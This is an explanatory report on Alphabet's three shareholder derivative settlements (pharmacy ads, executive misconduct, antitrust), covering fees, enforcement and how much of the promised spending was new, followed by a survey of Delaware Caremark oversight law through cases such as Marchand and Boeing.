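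Nobody opposed the motion. The plaintiffs and the special litigation committee both filed papers in its favor, so Walsh had to look for weaknesses in the deal himself. The committee's lawyers told him they had reviewed more than 40,000 documents and interviewed 19 people. The committee found that directors and managers had deliberated adequately over Rubin's and Singhal's packages and had good business reasons for them, mainly to keep two very valuable people from joining competitors. It found no evidence that managers had tried to hide the Rubin investigation from the compensation committee.

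Walsh did not rule on whether those findings were correct or whether the committee was independent, but he recorded the committee's defense of its independence. The committee pointed out that Ferguson had joined the board only in mid-2016, after all the disputed payouts. Mather was a director of Veem, a payments company. Google's venture capital fund and a firm linked to Doerr had invested in Veem, and Ferguson had invested indirectly. The committee argued that these ties were too small to matter.

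Walsh approved the deal partly because he thought the plaintiffs faced a "difficult and uncertain" path to taking control of the case from the board and its committee. The two sides fiercely disputed the merits, and he wrote that litigating them in public might do Alphabet more harm than good. He also believed that preventing similar incidents would be worth more to the company and its shareholders than any money it was likely to recover, and the reforms seemed to him well designed to prevent them.

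The first two reasons are strong. The plaintiffs estimated realistic damages on the misconduct claims at $50 million to $65 million, a small sum for Alphabet, and they might have recovered nothing. The last reason rests on a prediction. Walsh had the text of the reforms and the lawyers' descriptions of them, but he cited no evidence that similar measures had reduced harassment elsewhere. He seems to have thought the reforms' value needed more support, because he told the plaintiffs to address it with an expert's statement before the final hearing.

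He also gave Alphabet and the lawyers until October 26 to publish the notice to shareholders and set a November 16 deadline for written objections, so shareholders had at least three weeks to respond. Walsh gave the settlement final approval on November 30, according to Cohen Milstein's *In re Alphabet Shareholder Derivative Litigation*.

### What the lawyers asked for

The lawyers in the California and federal cases could ask for up to $29 million in fees and expenses, and those in the Delaware case for up to $11.33 million, according to the notice from Santa Clara County Superior Court. Alphabet and the individual defendants agreed not to oppose requests within those limits. Alphabet also agreed to have the defendants' insurers pay as much as their policies allowed, after the company covered its own share.

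Together the two limits come to $40.33 million. That is 13% of the $310 million commitment, which looks modest for such cases, but between 62% and 81% of what the plaintiffs thought they could realistically have won on the misconduct claims. The plaintiffs' lawyers preferred the comparison with the $310 million, and treated that spending promise as part of the concrete value they had won for Alphabet. As a check, they compared the fee with their *lodestar*, the hours they had worked multiplied by their hourly rates, and argued that the multiple was in the usual range.

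Walsh asked to see the lodestar figures before deciding on the fee. He noted that California's courts can reduce a fee when the reforms are worth little, and cited a 2005 appeal in which the court cut one to $150,000 because the governance changes were of modest value at best. But he wrote that the reforms at Alphabet appeared to support a substantial fee. He left the question to a separate hearing on February 4, 2021, according to Renne Public Law Group, one of the plaintiffs' law firms.

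In Delaware, a vice chancellor approved the other $11.3 million on December 23, 2020. Lawyers in these cases earn their fees for benefits to the company, and he remarked that benefits to people outside it complicated the arithmetic, as Montgomery (2020) reported in *Google Class Deal In Chancery Muddled By Benefit Math*. For example, if Alphabet pays for computer science classes, one of the listed programs, and the students go to work elsewhere, society may gain a lot while the company, on whose behalf the shareholders sued, gains almost nothing.

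In the antitrust settlement five years later, a federal judge awarded the lawyers $37 million of the $80 million they requested in fees (Eslinger, 2025, *Alphabet Judge OKs $500M Investor Deal But Slashes Fee Ask*).

### How long the promises last, and who can enforce them

Alphabet had a year to put the workplace and governance measures in place, and had to keep both the measures and the advisory council for at least five years. These periods began when the settlement took full effect, which could happen only after the time for appeals had passed, the courts had dismissed the related cases and the shareholders had withdrawn their demands. The final hearing was on November 30, 2020, so the settlement probably took effect in early 2021 at the earliest.

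If so, the five-year promises ran out in early 2026. By the time a shareholder sued over AI training data that November, Alphabet was probably free to drop the extra compliance meetings, the reports on executives' pay and the council itself, though it may have kept them by choice. The spending commitment lasts ten years, starting with the first full fiscal year after the effective date. If that date was in 2021, the ten years began in 2022 and Alphabet has until the end of 2031.

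The California court kept the power to interpret and enforce the agreement. A shareholder who had signed the settlement could go back to that court if Alphabet broke a promise, and the release does not bar such claims. Employees are not parties to the agreement, although many of its terms concern them. It lets some outsiders enforce only the releases, which protect people from being sued.

Enforcement would have been hard even for the shareholders who signed, because after 2021 nobody on the plaintiffs' side had much information or a financial reason to check whether Alphabet kept its word. Alphabet had no duty to send them progress reports, and the agreement provides for no outside monitor who reports to the court. Their lawyers had to return or destroy the internal documents they had received within 60 days of the effective date, though they could keep their court filings and their own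 notes. The lawyers would have to return fees only if a court overturned the settlement or reduced the fee, not if Alphabet failed to comply.

The board could also change the terms without the plaintiffs' consent. If it decided in good faith that a promise had become contrary to Alphabet's best interests, it could modify the promise after taking advice from outside lawyers and recording its reasons. The change had to be reasonably narrow and consistent with the settlement's purposes, and Alphabet had to notify the shareholders' lawyers at least 30 days before it took effect. Those lawyers could presumably ask the court to decide whether the board had met these conditions, but the business judgment rule would probably favor the directors.

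Under a separate clause, if a term conflicted with a statute or regulation, Alphabet would follow the law without having to notify the shareholders' lawyers first.

### After Google dropped its diversity targets

In February 2025, Google told employees that it would stop setting hiring targets for underrepresented groups. Most of the 2020 promises were probably still in force, with about a year left to run. But the settlement contains no hiring targets, so Google did not break it merely by dropping its targets.

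Google had also promised to keep including candidates from underrepresented groups in early discussions about hiring for director-level jobs and above. The board's nominating committee had promised to keep considering varied sets of candidates, and the advisory council still had to meet every quarter. Alphabet could have ended these commitments early only by using the clause on legal conflicts or the board's power to modify terms. The clause would have covered a new federal rule that made a particular program unlawful, but a general wish to move away from diversity programs would have needed a board decision, with reasons on record and notice to the shareholders' lawyers.

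The $310 million spending commitment is the easiest promise to keep after such a change in policy. The agreement did not divide the total among the four areas, so Alphabet can move money from hiring programs to computer science education or to programs that help small businesses get online. The word "underrepresented" appears in the descriptions of three areas, but the parties defined it broadly enough to include disadvantaged people of any background. Alphabet could therefore rename or redesign many programs and still count the spending toward the total.

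The agreement does less to guarantee public reporting on the money. The spending summary and the annual update on the council's work were to appear in Google's diversity report or its successor, but the agreement does not say what should happen if Google stops publishing such a report. In that case, Alphabet could keep spending and reporting to its own compensation committee, while outsiders would have no regular way to check whether it was on course to spend $310 million by the deadline.

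## Did Alphabet's other derivative settlements follow the same pattern?

Alphabet may already have spent most of the $310 million it promised in 2020. Its lawyer, Boris Feldman, told a federal judge on July 8, 2025 that the company had nearly met the ten-year commitment in five years, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2025). He had checked that morning with the employee in charge of it, but he gave no figures. He brought it up to reassure the judge about a new settlement that Alphabet wanted her to approve, under which it would spend $500 million on legal compliance.

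That settlement ended a derivative suit over antitrust violations. Google had reached an earlier one in 2014, before Alphabet existed, over advertisements for illegal online pharmacies. In both, as in the 2020 deal, the company promised to spend a large sum on its own operations and to report more to its directors, and the directors paid nothing. In 2025 the judge in the antitrust suit, Rita Lin, asked how much of the promised spending was new, and Alphabet's answers suggest that little of it was.

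### The pharmacy advertisements

Google's advertising system had carried ads from foreign online pharmacies that broke federal law. The company signed a non-prosecution agreement with the Justice Department, under which prosecutors agree not to bring charges if a company meets certain conditions. Shareholders filed the first derivative suit on August 29, 2011, and more followed in California and Delaware. The shareholders alleged that Google's directors had breached their duties by letting the ads run, and the directors denied this.

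As in 2019, some shareholders asked the board to sue and others claimed that asking would be futile. The choice made a difference in court, according to the case history in the *Stipulation of Settlement* (2014) from Robbins Geller, one of the plaintiffs' law firms. The federal court in Oakland dismissed the second group's complaint in May 2012 and again in September 2013, each time letting them try again. The City of Orlando's police pension fund had sent the board a demand in January 2012. Two directors, Diane Greene and Ann Mather, investigated it, and the board refused it a year after receiving it. The fund then sued, alleging that the refusal was unreasonable. The court let the fund's case continue on the same day in 2013 that it dismissed the other group's complaint.

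The plaintiffs therefore had one claim left when talks began in March 2014. Google had asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, and the court had not yet decided. The two sides spent a day in New York with a mediator, the retired federal judge Layn Phillips, and signed the settlement on August 7, 2014. Of the three settlements, only this one came after a judge had ruled on whether the complaints were legally sufficient.

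Google agreed to create a "User Safety Initiative" to disrupt rogue online pharmacies and to use outside services to screen pharmacy ads. Its general counsel or a senior compliance official had to report to the board's audit committee twice a year on how the company enforced its advertising policies. The committee would also get a written audit or outside review of Google's online advertising compliance at least once every two years. Google also added a rule that an employee convicted of a job-related felony would normally be fired without severance.

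A committee of independent directors approved these terms on August 4, 2014. That same day, the compensation committee received the email asking it to approve Andy Rubin's stock grants. The new severance rule did not affect his exit package because it applied only after a felony conviction.

Google promised to spend at least $50 million a year for five years, or $250 million in total, on product quality, policy enforcement and the new initiative. It could meet part of this commitment "through the direction of existing resources," so money it was already spending could count. In other ways the terms were stricter than those of 2020. They set a minimum for each year, and Google needed a court order to change the reforms or the funding, whereas the 2020 agreement lets the board modify its promises on its own judgment. Google also agreed to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers $9.9 million, subject to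 the court's approval.

### The antitrust suits

On December 3, 2021, pension funds for Detroit's police and firefighters and for employees of Bucks County, Pennsylvania, sued Alphabet's directors and several officers. They alleged that the board had failed for more than a decade to control the risk that Google was breaking antitrust law in search, advertising technology and its app store. They also alleged that the board kept receiving red flags and ignored them because insiders controlled it. Their complaint was much closer to a Caremark claim than the 2019 case was.

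The funds obtained almost 2,000 pages of company records before suing. Afterwards, Alphabet gave their lawyers 1.1 million pages that it had already produced to the Texas attorney general, and later 52,818 pages of exhibits from antitrust trials. According to the *Joint Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2025), which the funds' law firm, Scott+Scott, filed with the court, the parties paused the case in April 2022 and kept extending the pause while the antitrust cases went ahead. By the summer of 2025, Google had lost three of those, one over each of the businesses in the complaint. Alphabet maintained that the funds could not show that a demand on the board would have been futile, but the parties settled before a judge decided this.

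Phillips mediated again, in three full-day sessions between December 2022 and September 2024. In February 2025 the parties asked him to propose the size of the spending commitment, and they accepted his proposal within a week. He then proposed a fee for the lawyers, which the parties also accepted. Because the $500 million came out of a mediation, nobody had needed to compare it with Alphabet's existing budget, and this caused trouble when the judge asked for that comparison.

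### A new board committee and two management bodies

The settlement's main result is the Risk and Compliance Committee of Alphabet's board. To get it, the pension funds negotiated to remove most of the compliance responsibilities that other shareholders had won for the audit committee in 2020. Their lead lawyer, Patrick Coughlin, argued that the audit committee focused mainly on the company's accounts and that compliance needed its own directors. If he was right, the 2020 change had put compliance on a busy committee's agenda without getting it much attention. His evidence was thin, though, because his clients had collected their board records from 2021 on, probably too early to show how the renamed committee worked.

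Two bodies of executives support the new committee.

| Body | Members | Reports to | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk and Compliance Committee | Directors chosen by the board | The full board, which keeps final responsibility | Oversees regulatory and compliance matters, and receives periodic updates on the main risks |
| Trust & Compliance Council | Senior vice presidents, several of whom must report directly to the chief executive; meets at least quarterly | The board committee, which it assists | Discusses major compliance projects and risks rated high or critical, and recommends priorities and resources |
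| Trust & Compliance Steering Committee | Vice presidents from different functions and product areas; meets at least six times a year | The council | Coordinates large compliance projects and passes problems upward |

The clause that creates the board committee sets no test of independence and lets the board choose the members, although the plaintiffs' lawyers called the committee independent. The council is formally responsible for Google and its subsidiaries, so the board committee alone appears to oversee Alphabet's businesses outside Google.

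None of the clauses that define this work mentions artificial intelligence, but they require compliance staff to assess "new or changing" areas of compliance risk, with competition as the only named example. AI fits that wording wherever a law applies to it. Feldman told Lin that within two years most of the $500 million could go to AI regulation in Europe. The plaintiffs' lawyers wrote in Scott+Scott's *Co-Lead Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2025) that the reforms would help if Google used its dominance to push its own AI products. Both treated AI as a legal risk. A dangerous model that broke no law would fit the committee's remit less well.

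Alphabet also promised to preserve the internal chat messages of employees under a legal hold, an instruction to keep evidence for a lawsuit. Google's chats had disappeared after 24 hours by default, and one federal court had sanctioned the company for leaving employees to decide what to save. The governance terms must last at least four years from final approval, until the end of September 2029. The board committee must receive an update on Alphabet's progress in carrying them out by March 2027.

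### How much of the $500 million was new?

On June 18, 2025, Lin (2025) questioned the figure in *Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing*, pointing out that Alphabet had agreed to spend $500 million in total and "not to spend an additional $500 million." She asked how much the company had expected to spend on compliance and oversight over the next ten years without a settlement, and which of the promised reforms were already in place.

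In Freshfields' *Defendants' Response to Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025), Alphabet's lawyers said the company did not track all its compliance spending centrally, and they gave no figure for how much would be new, calling any division between new and expected spending "purely speculative." They argued that the settlement was valuable because it guaranteed a minimum, whereas without it Alphabet could spend as little as it liked. The plaintiffs' lawyers left the question of how much spending was new to Alphabet.

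Lin told both sides at the July hearing that the reply "set off a lot of alarm bells." She found it incredible that Alphabet would commit to spending at least $500 million without a reasonable estimate of its current spending. She compared this to promising her teenage son an allowance of at least $15 after giving him $20 for ten years, and said he would not value that promise much.

Feldman then gave the costs of "RegReady" (regulatory readiness), Alphabet's project to centralize its compliance work. The project cost $11 million in 2022, $40 million in 2023 and $78 million in 2024, and he was almost certain that 2025 would cost more. These figures covered more than setting up the project, but they excluded much ordinary compliance work, such as the staff who guard against money laundering through Google Pay. He also expected Alphabet to spend the $500 million in much less than ten years,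 though he would not promise it.

Lin concluded that Alphabet would probably have spent far more than $500 million on compliance over the decade anyway, and that the board committee was the real benefit. Feldman agreed, telling her she had "articulated it brilliantly." Coughlin pushed back slightly, saying the plaintiffs had insisted on the money to make sure Alphabet carried out the reforms.

The RegReady figures support Lin. Alphabet spent $78 million on the project in 2024, while the commitment averages $50 million a year over ten years. At the 2024 rate, RegReady alone would have passed $500 million in the seventh year. The commitment also covers "global compliance efforts", so Alphabet can count spending outside RegReady toward it.

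A month after the hearing, the plaintiffs' lawyers were still presenting the sum as a large increase. In their motion for final approval, they called it nearly four times what Alphabet had spent on regulatory readiness in the previous three years. The ratio is correct, since Alphabet spent $129 million over those years, but it compares ten years of future spending with three years of spending on a project that had barely started in the first year.

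A spending minimum gives some protection against cuts, for instance if regulators lose interest. But a company that had just lost three antitrust cases was unlikely to cut its compliance budget below $50 million a year.

The early spending of the $310 million is open to a similar reading. Feldman offered it as a sign that Alphabet takes such commitments seriously, and perhaps it does. But meeting a ten-year target in half the time could also mean that Alphabet was already on track to spend that much. Feldman dated the start to 2020, but the ten-year period in that agreement probably began in 2022, so Alphabet may have spent the money even faster than he said. Because the agreement set no baseline, we can't tell which explanation is right.

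### Which reforms did the suit cause?

Lin also doubted that the suit had produced most of the compliance reforms. Alphabet had started on them in 2021 or 2022, while several governments were investigating it, and she thought the investigations were a more likely cause. Alphabet's lawyers conceded that the company might have adopted some of the measures without the suit, but noted that it made the changes after the funds sued and that Delaware courts presume a link between a timely suit and a benefit that follows it.

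Feldman also argued that if judges gave plaintiffs no credit for reforms a company makes during a lawsuit, the next plaintiffs would tell him to hold off on reforms until they had a deal. He had a point about incentives, but it does not show that this suit caused these reforms. A rule based on it would also pay lawyers for changes that regulators had forced.

The evidence that the lawsuit led to the board committee is stronger. Feldman told Lin that the committee was "a hundred percent this lawsuit," and both sides described it as the hardest issue in the negotiations. Both wanted the settlement approved, so they had a reason to make these claims. But Alphabet rebuilt much of its compliance system under regulatory pressure between 2022 and 2025 without creating a board committee dedicated to compliance, and created one only when the settlement required it.

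It is less certain whether the committee solves the problem alleged in the complaint. The funds alleged that the board ignored red flags it had been told about, but the settlement mostly ensures that directors hear about red flags. Lin asked the plaintiffs to explain. Their written answer, Scott+Scott's *Response to June 18, 2025 Court Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025), was a few sentences long and essentially predicted that regular oversight would help the board deal with warnings.

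At the hearing, Coughlin shifted his emphasis to the many warnings that he said had never reached the directors, because product teams made the risky decisions themselves. His examples included Google's move into running an advertising exchange in 2008, when it already worked for both the buyers and the sellers of ads. Lin accepted that the committee would help in such cases. But Coughlin also described minutes showing that the board had learned of European complaints over Google's search contracts. By his count, fines of $8.2 billion followed, and nothing changed. The directors already knew of the problem in that case, so more information would not have helped. Lin acknowledged this gap and said it was hard to imagine any reform that would deal directly with insider control of the board.

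### The judge approves the deal and cuts the fee

Lin gave preliminary approval that day because of the committee. She also had the parties post the hearing transcript on the settlement website, so that shareholders could read that the money was not the main benefit before deciding whether to object. In August, the defendants supported the deal and took no position on the lawyers' pay (Freshfields, *Defendants' Response to Co-Lead Plaintiffs' Motion for Final Approval of Settlement*, 2025). Lin ordered more briefing on September 17, and one of the plaintiffs' lawyers followed with a sworn statement eight days later (Johnson, *Declaration of Geoffrey M. Johnson*, 2025).

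The judge approved the settlement on September 30 and awarded $37 million in fees, 46% of the $80 million requested, Eslinger reported. In July, she had warned the lawyers that she had "a lot of hesitation" about paying $80 million for reading documents from other cases. She thought they were benefiting in part from litigation that others had mostly finished. She gave them full credit for studying the board's own records, and said she would probably base the fee on the hours they had worked.

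Scott+Scott's *Co-Lead Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Attorneys' Fees and Expenses* (2025) argues that the outcome came solely from the lawyers' own efforts and not from "parallel government action." That claim is hard to reconcile with the more than a million pages first produced to the Texas attorney general and the three years the case spent on hold to await the antitrust trials. The claim is stronger for the board committee, which no antitrust case had created. The lawyers proposed that Alphabet's directors and officers insurance cover their fee, and asked for $50,000 for each of the two pension funds.

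Lin entered final judgment on October 22, 2025, and her court will keep jurisdiction over how Alphabet carries out the settlement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025). Someone would still have to notice a breach for the court to act on it. The plaintiffs' lawyers told Lin that Alphabet's tracking of the money would allow "external oversight," but the spending clause does not require the company to report to them or to the court. A separate clause requires only that Alphabet keep records of its compliance in central repositories.

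### The three settlements compared

| | Pharmacy ads (2014) | Misconduct and Google+ (2020) | Antitrust (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Justice Department agreement over illegal ads | Press reports on executives' exit pay and a hidden data bug | Government and private antitrust cases |
| First suit to signed settlement | 3 years | 19 months | 3½ years |
| Spending promised | At least $250 million over 5 years | $310 million over up to 10 years | At least $500 million over up to 10 years |
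| Was the money new? | Not necessarily; existing resources counted | Not necessarily; no baseline | Probably little of it |
| Board-level change | Regular reports to the audit committee | Compliance added to the audit committee's duties, and more reports on executive misconduct | Separate Risk and Compliance Committee |
| Payment by directors or officers | None | None | None |
| Plaintiffs' lawyers' fees | $9.9 million agreed, subject to court approval | Requests of up to $40.33 million | $37 million awarded of $80 million requested |

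In each case, federal prosecutors, newspapers or antitrust enforcers had already exposed most of what Google had done, and the shareholders' lawyers used those findings to bargain for changes in how the company is run. The lawyers also found new evidence in 2019, when their records request uncovered the emails approving Rubin's stock.

The promised spending has doubled since 2014, but none of the three agreements required the company to spend more than it otherwise would have. Such a promise suits all sides because the plaintiffs' lawyers can measure their fee against a large number, the company pays largely for things it needs anyway, and the directors get a release without paying. The terms probably look so alike partly because many of the same people were involved. Phillips mediated the 2014 and 2025 deals, Feldman represented the company in both, and Scott+Scott had been one of the plaintiffs'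 firms in the 2019 litigation. Larry Page, Sergey Brin, John Doerr, Ram Shriram and Ann Mather were defendants all three times.

The size of the spending promise did not reliably predict the lawyers' fee. The fee was 4% of the promised sum in 2014 and 7.4% in 2025, and could have reached 13% in 2020. Lin gave the promised sum the least weight, after asking a question any judge could ask about such a promise.

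The board-level changes grew from one settlement to the next. The audit committee first received reports on one kind of advertising, then took on a general duty to oversee compliance, which the board later gave to a separate committee. Each settlement guaranteed its reforms for a limited period, at least five years in 2014 and 2020 and at least four in 2025.

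## What must a Caremark claim prove, and how often does it succeed?

The pension funds in the antitrust suit alleged that Alphabet's directors had ignored warnings for more than a decade, but they settled before a judge decided whether their evidence was enough. To win, they would have had to prove bad faith. That rule goes back to a 1996 decision in which Chancellor William Allen of the Delaware Court of Chancery approved a settlement over illegal payments to doctors by Caremark, a health care company. Allen called failed oversight "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. Ervine (2026) cited his remark in *Duty of Oversight* and added that Delaware courts had seemed more receptive to such claims for a number of years.

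### Two ways to fail at oversight

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in 2006, in *Stone v. Ritter*, a suit that shareholders of the bank AmSouth lost. A plaintiff can win by proving either that the directors "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls," or that they had such a system but consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring red flags in its reports.

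Suppose the law requires the ferry company from Nora's case to inspect its hulls every year. If the board never arranged to hear about inspections, she could sue over the missing system. If the coast guard wrote to the board that the company was forging its inspection records and the directors did nothing, she could sue over the ignored warning. She would probably lose if the directors read the inspection reports and approved a repair program that turned out to be too slow.

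Both kinds of claim require bad faith, which under Delaware precedent means the directors knew they were not doing their duty. Justice Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Supreme Court, sitting as a trial judge, restated this test in August 2026 when she dismissed a suit against Boeing's directors (Zurn, 2026, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*). Gross negligence is not enough, even though Delaware's corporate cases define it as close to recklessness.

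Plaintiffs almost never have a director's written admission that he knowingly neglected his duty, so they ask the judge to infer it from the board's conduct. A board has probably acted deliberately if it makes no effort to learn about the company's most important legal risk, or if it reads about a crime and moves on to the next agenda item. At the start of a case, the plaintiff needs only detailed facts that make the inference reasonable, but the judge also starts by presuming that the directors acted in good faith.

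The bad-faith requirement makes these claims hard to win but also worth bringing. Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation statute lets a company's charter exempt directors from damages for breaching the duty of care. Most large companies have such a clause, so a shareholder who proved only that directors were careless would recover no damages from them. The statute does not let a charter excuse disloyalty or bad faith, and Delaware treats a bad-faith failure of oversight as a breach of loyalty. Directors who are found to have acted in bad faith can therefore be personally liable for damages, and the company generally cannot reimburse them for the judgment.

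### Breaking the law and taking risks

Suppose the ferry company's board buys a fast new ship that burns too much fuel, and the company loses $20 million. Nora has no oversight claim, because the directors only made a bad business decision. But if the directors learn that captains are illegally dumping waste oil in the harbor and let them continue because proper disposal costs money, she has a strong claim.

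A Delaware court drew this line most clearly in 2009, dismissing a suit that blamed Citigroup's directors for ignoring signs of trouble in the mortgage market. It reasoned that judges can hardly ever tell in hindsight whether directors weighed a business risk correctly, and that holding directors liable for misjudging one would invite judges to second-guess business decisions. In a 2023 ruling quoted by Zurn, a judge wrote, "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." Legal compliance is different because directors have no discretion to deliberately break positive law, meaning binding statutes and regulations.

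In 2022 the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to SolarWinds, after hackers had used the company's software to get into its customers' systems. No statute or regulation required the level of security that the plaintiffs said the board should have ensured, so the court held that how much to spend on keeping out criminals was a business decision. The judge noted that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, though he could imagine an extreme case that might justify it. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2023.

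Directors' liability under Caremark depends heavily on what lawmakers have enacted. Neglect that creates no liability one year can create substantial liability the next if a regulation takes effect in between. This matters for AI because a model can be dangerous and still legal.

Delaware decisions leave some doubt about whether a Caremark claim requires a legal violation. Zurn quoted a 2023 decision under which a red flag must warn that the company "was violating the law or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma." Read literally, the second half could cover a lawful practice that is about to cause a disaster. But she also quoted a 2024 decision under which the risks that directors ignored "must be legal violations." The narrower wording better matches the outcomes of past cases. A plaintiff whose company has harmed many people lawfully would have to rely on the broader wording.

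At the other extreme, some directors break the law for profit. In 2011 the Court of Chancery found it plausible that the leaders of Massey Energy, a coal company, had knowingly flouted mine safety laws to cut costs. A plaintiff with such facts doesn't need to show that anyone ignored a report. In an October 2026 post on CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* page, Robert Rhee treats knowing lawbreaking as a form of bad faith separate from failed oversight.

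### Silence in the boardroom

Listeria in ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people in 2015. Jack Marchand, a shareholder, alleged that the board had no system for overseeing food safety. The Court of Chancery dismissed his suit, but the Delaware Supreme Court revived it in 2019 in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. The court reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it themselves. Managers' dealings with food inspectors were not enough, because the board needed its own way of getting food safety information.

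Plaintiffs must still prove bad faith after the ruling, but courts can infer it more easily when a board is silent about the risk that matters most to its business. According to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026), it became easier for oversight claims to survive a motion to dismiss. A few months after the ruling, the Court of Chancery let a similar claim proceed against the directors of the drug developer Clovis Oncology.

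Two Boeing 737 MAX airplanes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In the first Boeing suit, shareholders alleged that before the crashes the board had no committee responsible for airplane safety and did not regularly discuss the subject. On September 7, 2021, Zurn, then a vice chancellor, let the claim go forward. Safety was as central to an airplane manufacturer as clean equipment was to Blue Bell.

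A 2025 case showed that occasional updates to the board do not replace a reporting system. The administrator of the bankruptcy plan for Teligent, a drug company, sued former directors and officers over their oversight of compliance with Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requirements. According to *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (Bonadurer, 2026), the complaint described a long period with no board committee for FDA compliance, no rule requiring managers to report problems upward, and no system for training staff on their obligations. The defendants answered that managers had updated the board from time to time, but the court rejected this because managers had been free to decide whether and when to do so.

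The plaintiff in that case had an unusual advantage because he was suing for the company directly. He did not have to show that asking the board to sue would have been futile, and his complaint faced a lower standard, so a shareholder with the same facts might have lost.

The court dismissed his claim that Teligent's directors had ignored red flags. They had heard about FDA warning letters and inspection findings, but his own allegations suggested that nobody had fully explained how serious these were. Stronger proof that information did not reach the board makes it harder to prove that the board knew something and ignored it. Plaintiffs often allege both failures, and may have to choose the one their documents support.

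### Warnings that directors ignored

In January 2026 the Court of Chancery allowed an oversight claim over sexual misconduct at eXp World Holdings, a real estate brokerage, to proceed in *Los Angeles City Employees' Retirement System v. Sanford*. The pension fund alleged that leading agents had drugged and sexually assaulted women at company events and that senior leaders failed to respond properly to reports they received. Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick found it reasonable to infer that the board "effectively did nothing" about the red flags, as Jarvis (2026) reported in *EXp Brass Can't Shake Claims It Ignored Sexual Misconduct*. The court has not decided whether the allegations are true, according to HRD's *Delaware court lets eXp rape-culture lawsuit proceed against leaders*.

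The plaintiffs who sued Alphabet in 2019 had no such ruling to cite. It would have helped their claim that directors had tolerated a hostile workplace more than their claim over the payments to Rubin and Singhal, which committee members had approved. The point is still open in Delaware. The Court of Chancery rejected this kind of claim in *Credit Glory* in late 2025, and McCormick wrote her detailed opinion in "obvious anticipation of Supreme Court review," according to *Del. Court Board Failed to Respond to Sexual Misconduct Red Flags* (2026) on The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' liability.

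In McDonald's, the earlier case on workplace misconduct, the Court of Chancery refused in January 2023 to dismiss an oversight claim against a former executive who had run the company's human resources department. The decision mattered mainly because it applied the duty of oversight to officers, whereas earlier Caremark cases had concerned directors. In the later Teligent ruling, claims against the chief executive and the chief scientific officer went ahead because FDA compliance was part of their jobs, while the claim against the chief financial officer failed because compliance was not part of his.

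The court eventually dismissed the McDonald's suit because the board had tried to repair the company's workplace culture, Bloomberg Law reported. Both suits concerned sexual misconduct, but the eXp board allegedly did nothing, so the two outcomes are consistent.

Directors can act in bad faith even while planning a response, if they choose to let lawbreaking continue. In *Brewer v. Turner* (2025), a suit against the directors of Regions Bank, the directors had not ignored the problem. But they had delayed for a year and a half, and McCormick considered it reasonable to infer that they had kept an illegal practice going until they could replace its revenue. She also accepted a former executive's complaint as a red flag, although Delaware judges had usually treated whistleblowers' complaints as mere accusations. And she held that several warnings could together amount to a red flag even if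 none was serious enough alone. Yim, Cohen and colleagues cite the case in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* as an example of a broader view of liability than Zurn took in 2026.

### Boeing's second suit

The first Boeing suit settled in November 2021, two months after the court refused to dismiss it. Boeing received $237.5 million, and its board agreed to reforms. It created an independent Aerospace Safety Committee and a safety organization that reported to the committee, promised that at least three directors would have experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and separated the jobs of chief executive and chair. That January, Boeing had also signed an agreement with the Justice Department to avoid prosecution, which required a $243.6 million penalty, more than $2 billion in compensation and compliance duties.

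On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at 15,000 feet, slightly injuring eight people. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to repair faulty rivets and never put them back. They made no record of the removal and closed the panel without a quality inspection. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then audited Boeing and alleged 97 instances of noncompliance, and the Justice Department concluded that the company had broken the 2021 agreement.

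Three public pension systems sued 25 current and former directors and officers. One of their law firms, Scott+Scott, was also pursuing the antitrust suit against Alphabet. The pension systems argued that the board had seen dozens of red flags, and supported this with 95 pages of allegations drawn from three years of reports to the board and its committees. Commentators called it a "repeat offender" suit because its theory was that a company that misbehaves, reforms and then fails again should face stiffer liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026).

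Zurn dismissed the case on August 13, 2026. The documents showed that the board had discussed airplane safety at every meeting and that a safety committee had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. She agreed with the defendants that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is," and wrote that the plaintiffs' theory risked turning thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty."

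She also explained why the individual warnings fell short. A red flag has to point to misconduct similar to what later caused the harm. Reports of an inexperienced workforce, faulty parts from a supplier and work done out of order described business risk. The plaintiffs did not connect reports of debris left inside airplanes, poor control of tools and retaliation against inspectors to the missing bolts. The board knew that the FAA had sent Boeing letters of investigation, but the plaintiffs did not show that it knew what the letters were about.

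The plaintiffs' best evidence concerned "stamping," workers' certification that they have completed a required step. Managers told the board's audit committee in 2023 that the rate of false or faulty stamps had stayed steady since 2021 and that efforts to reduce it had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement." Although stamping was a legal duty and the directors had been told that violations were continuing, Zurn saw no red flag, because the same reports described new training, analysis of causes and better monitoring. On her reading, a serious effort to fix a problem protects the board even if it fails.

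Her treatment of the FAA letters is harder to defend because it gives directors an incentive not to ask questions. Those who received a vague report were safer than if they had asked for details. Under Delaware law, a board whose reports are too vague to be useful may instead face the other kind of claim, over the lack of a proper reporting system. But that claim requires an utter failure to set up such a system, and Boeing's board was far from that.

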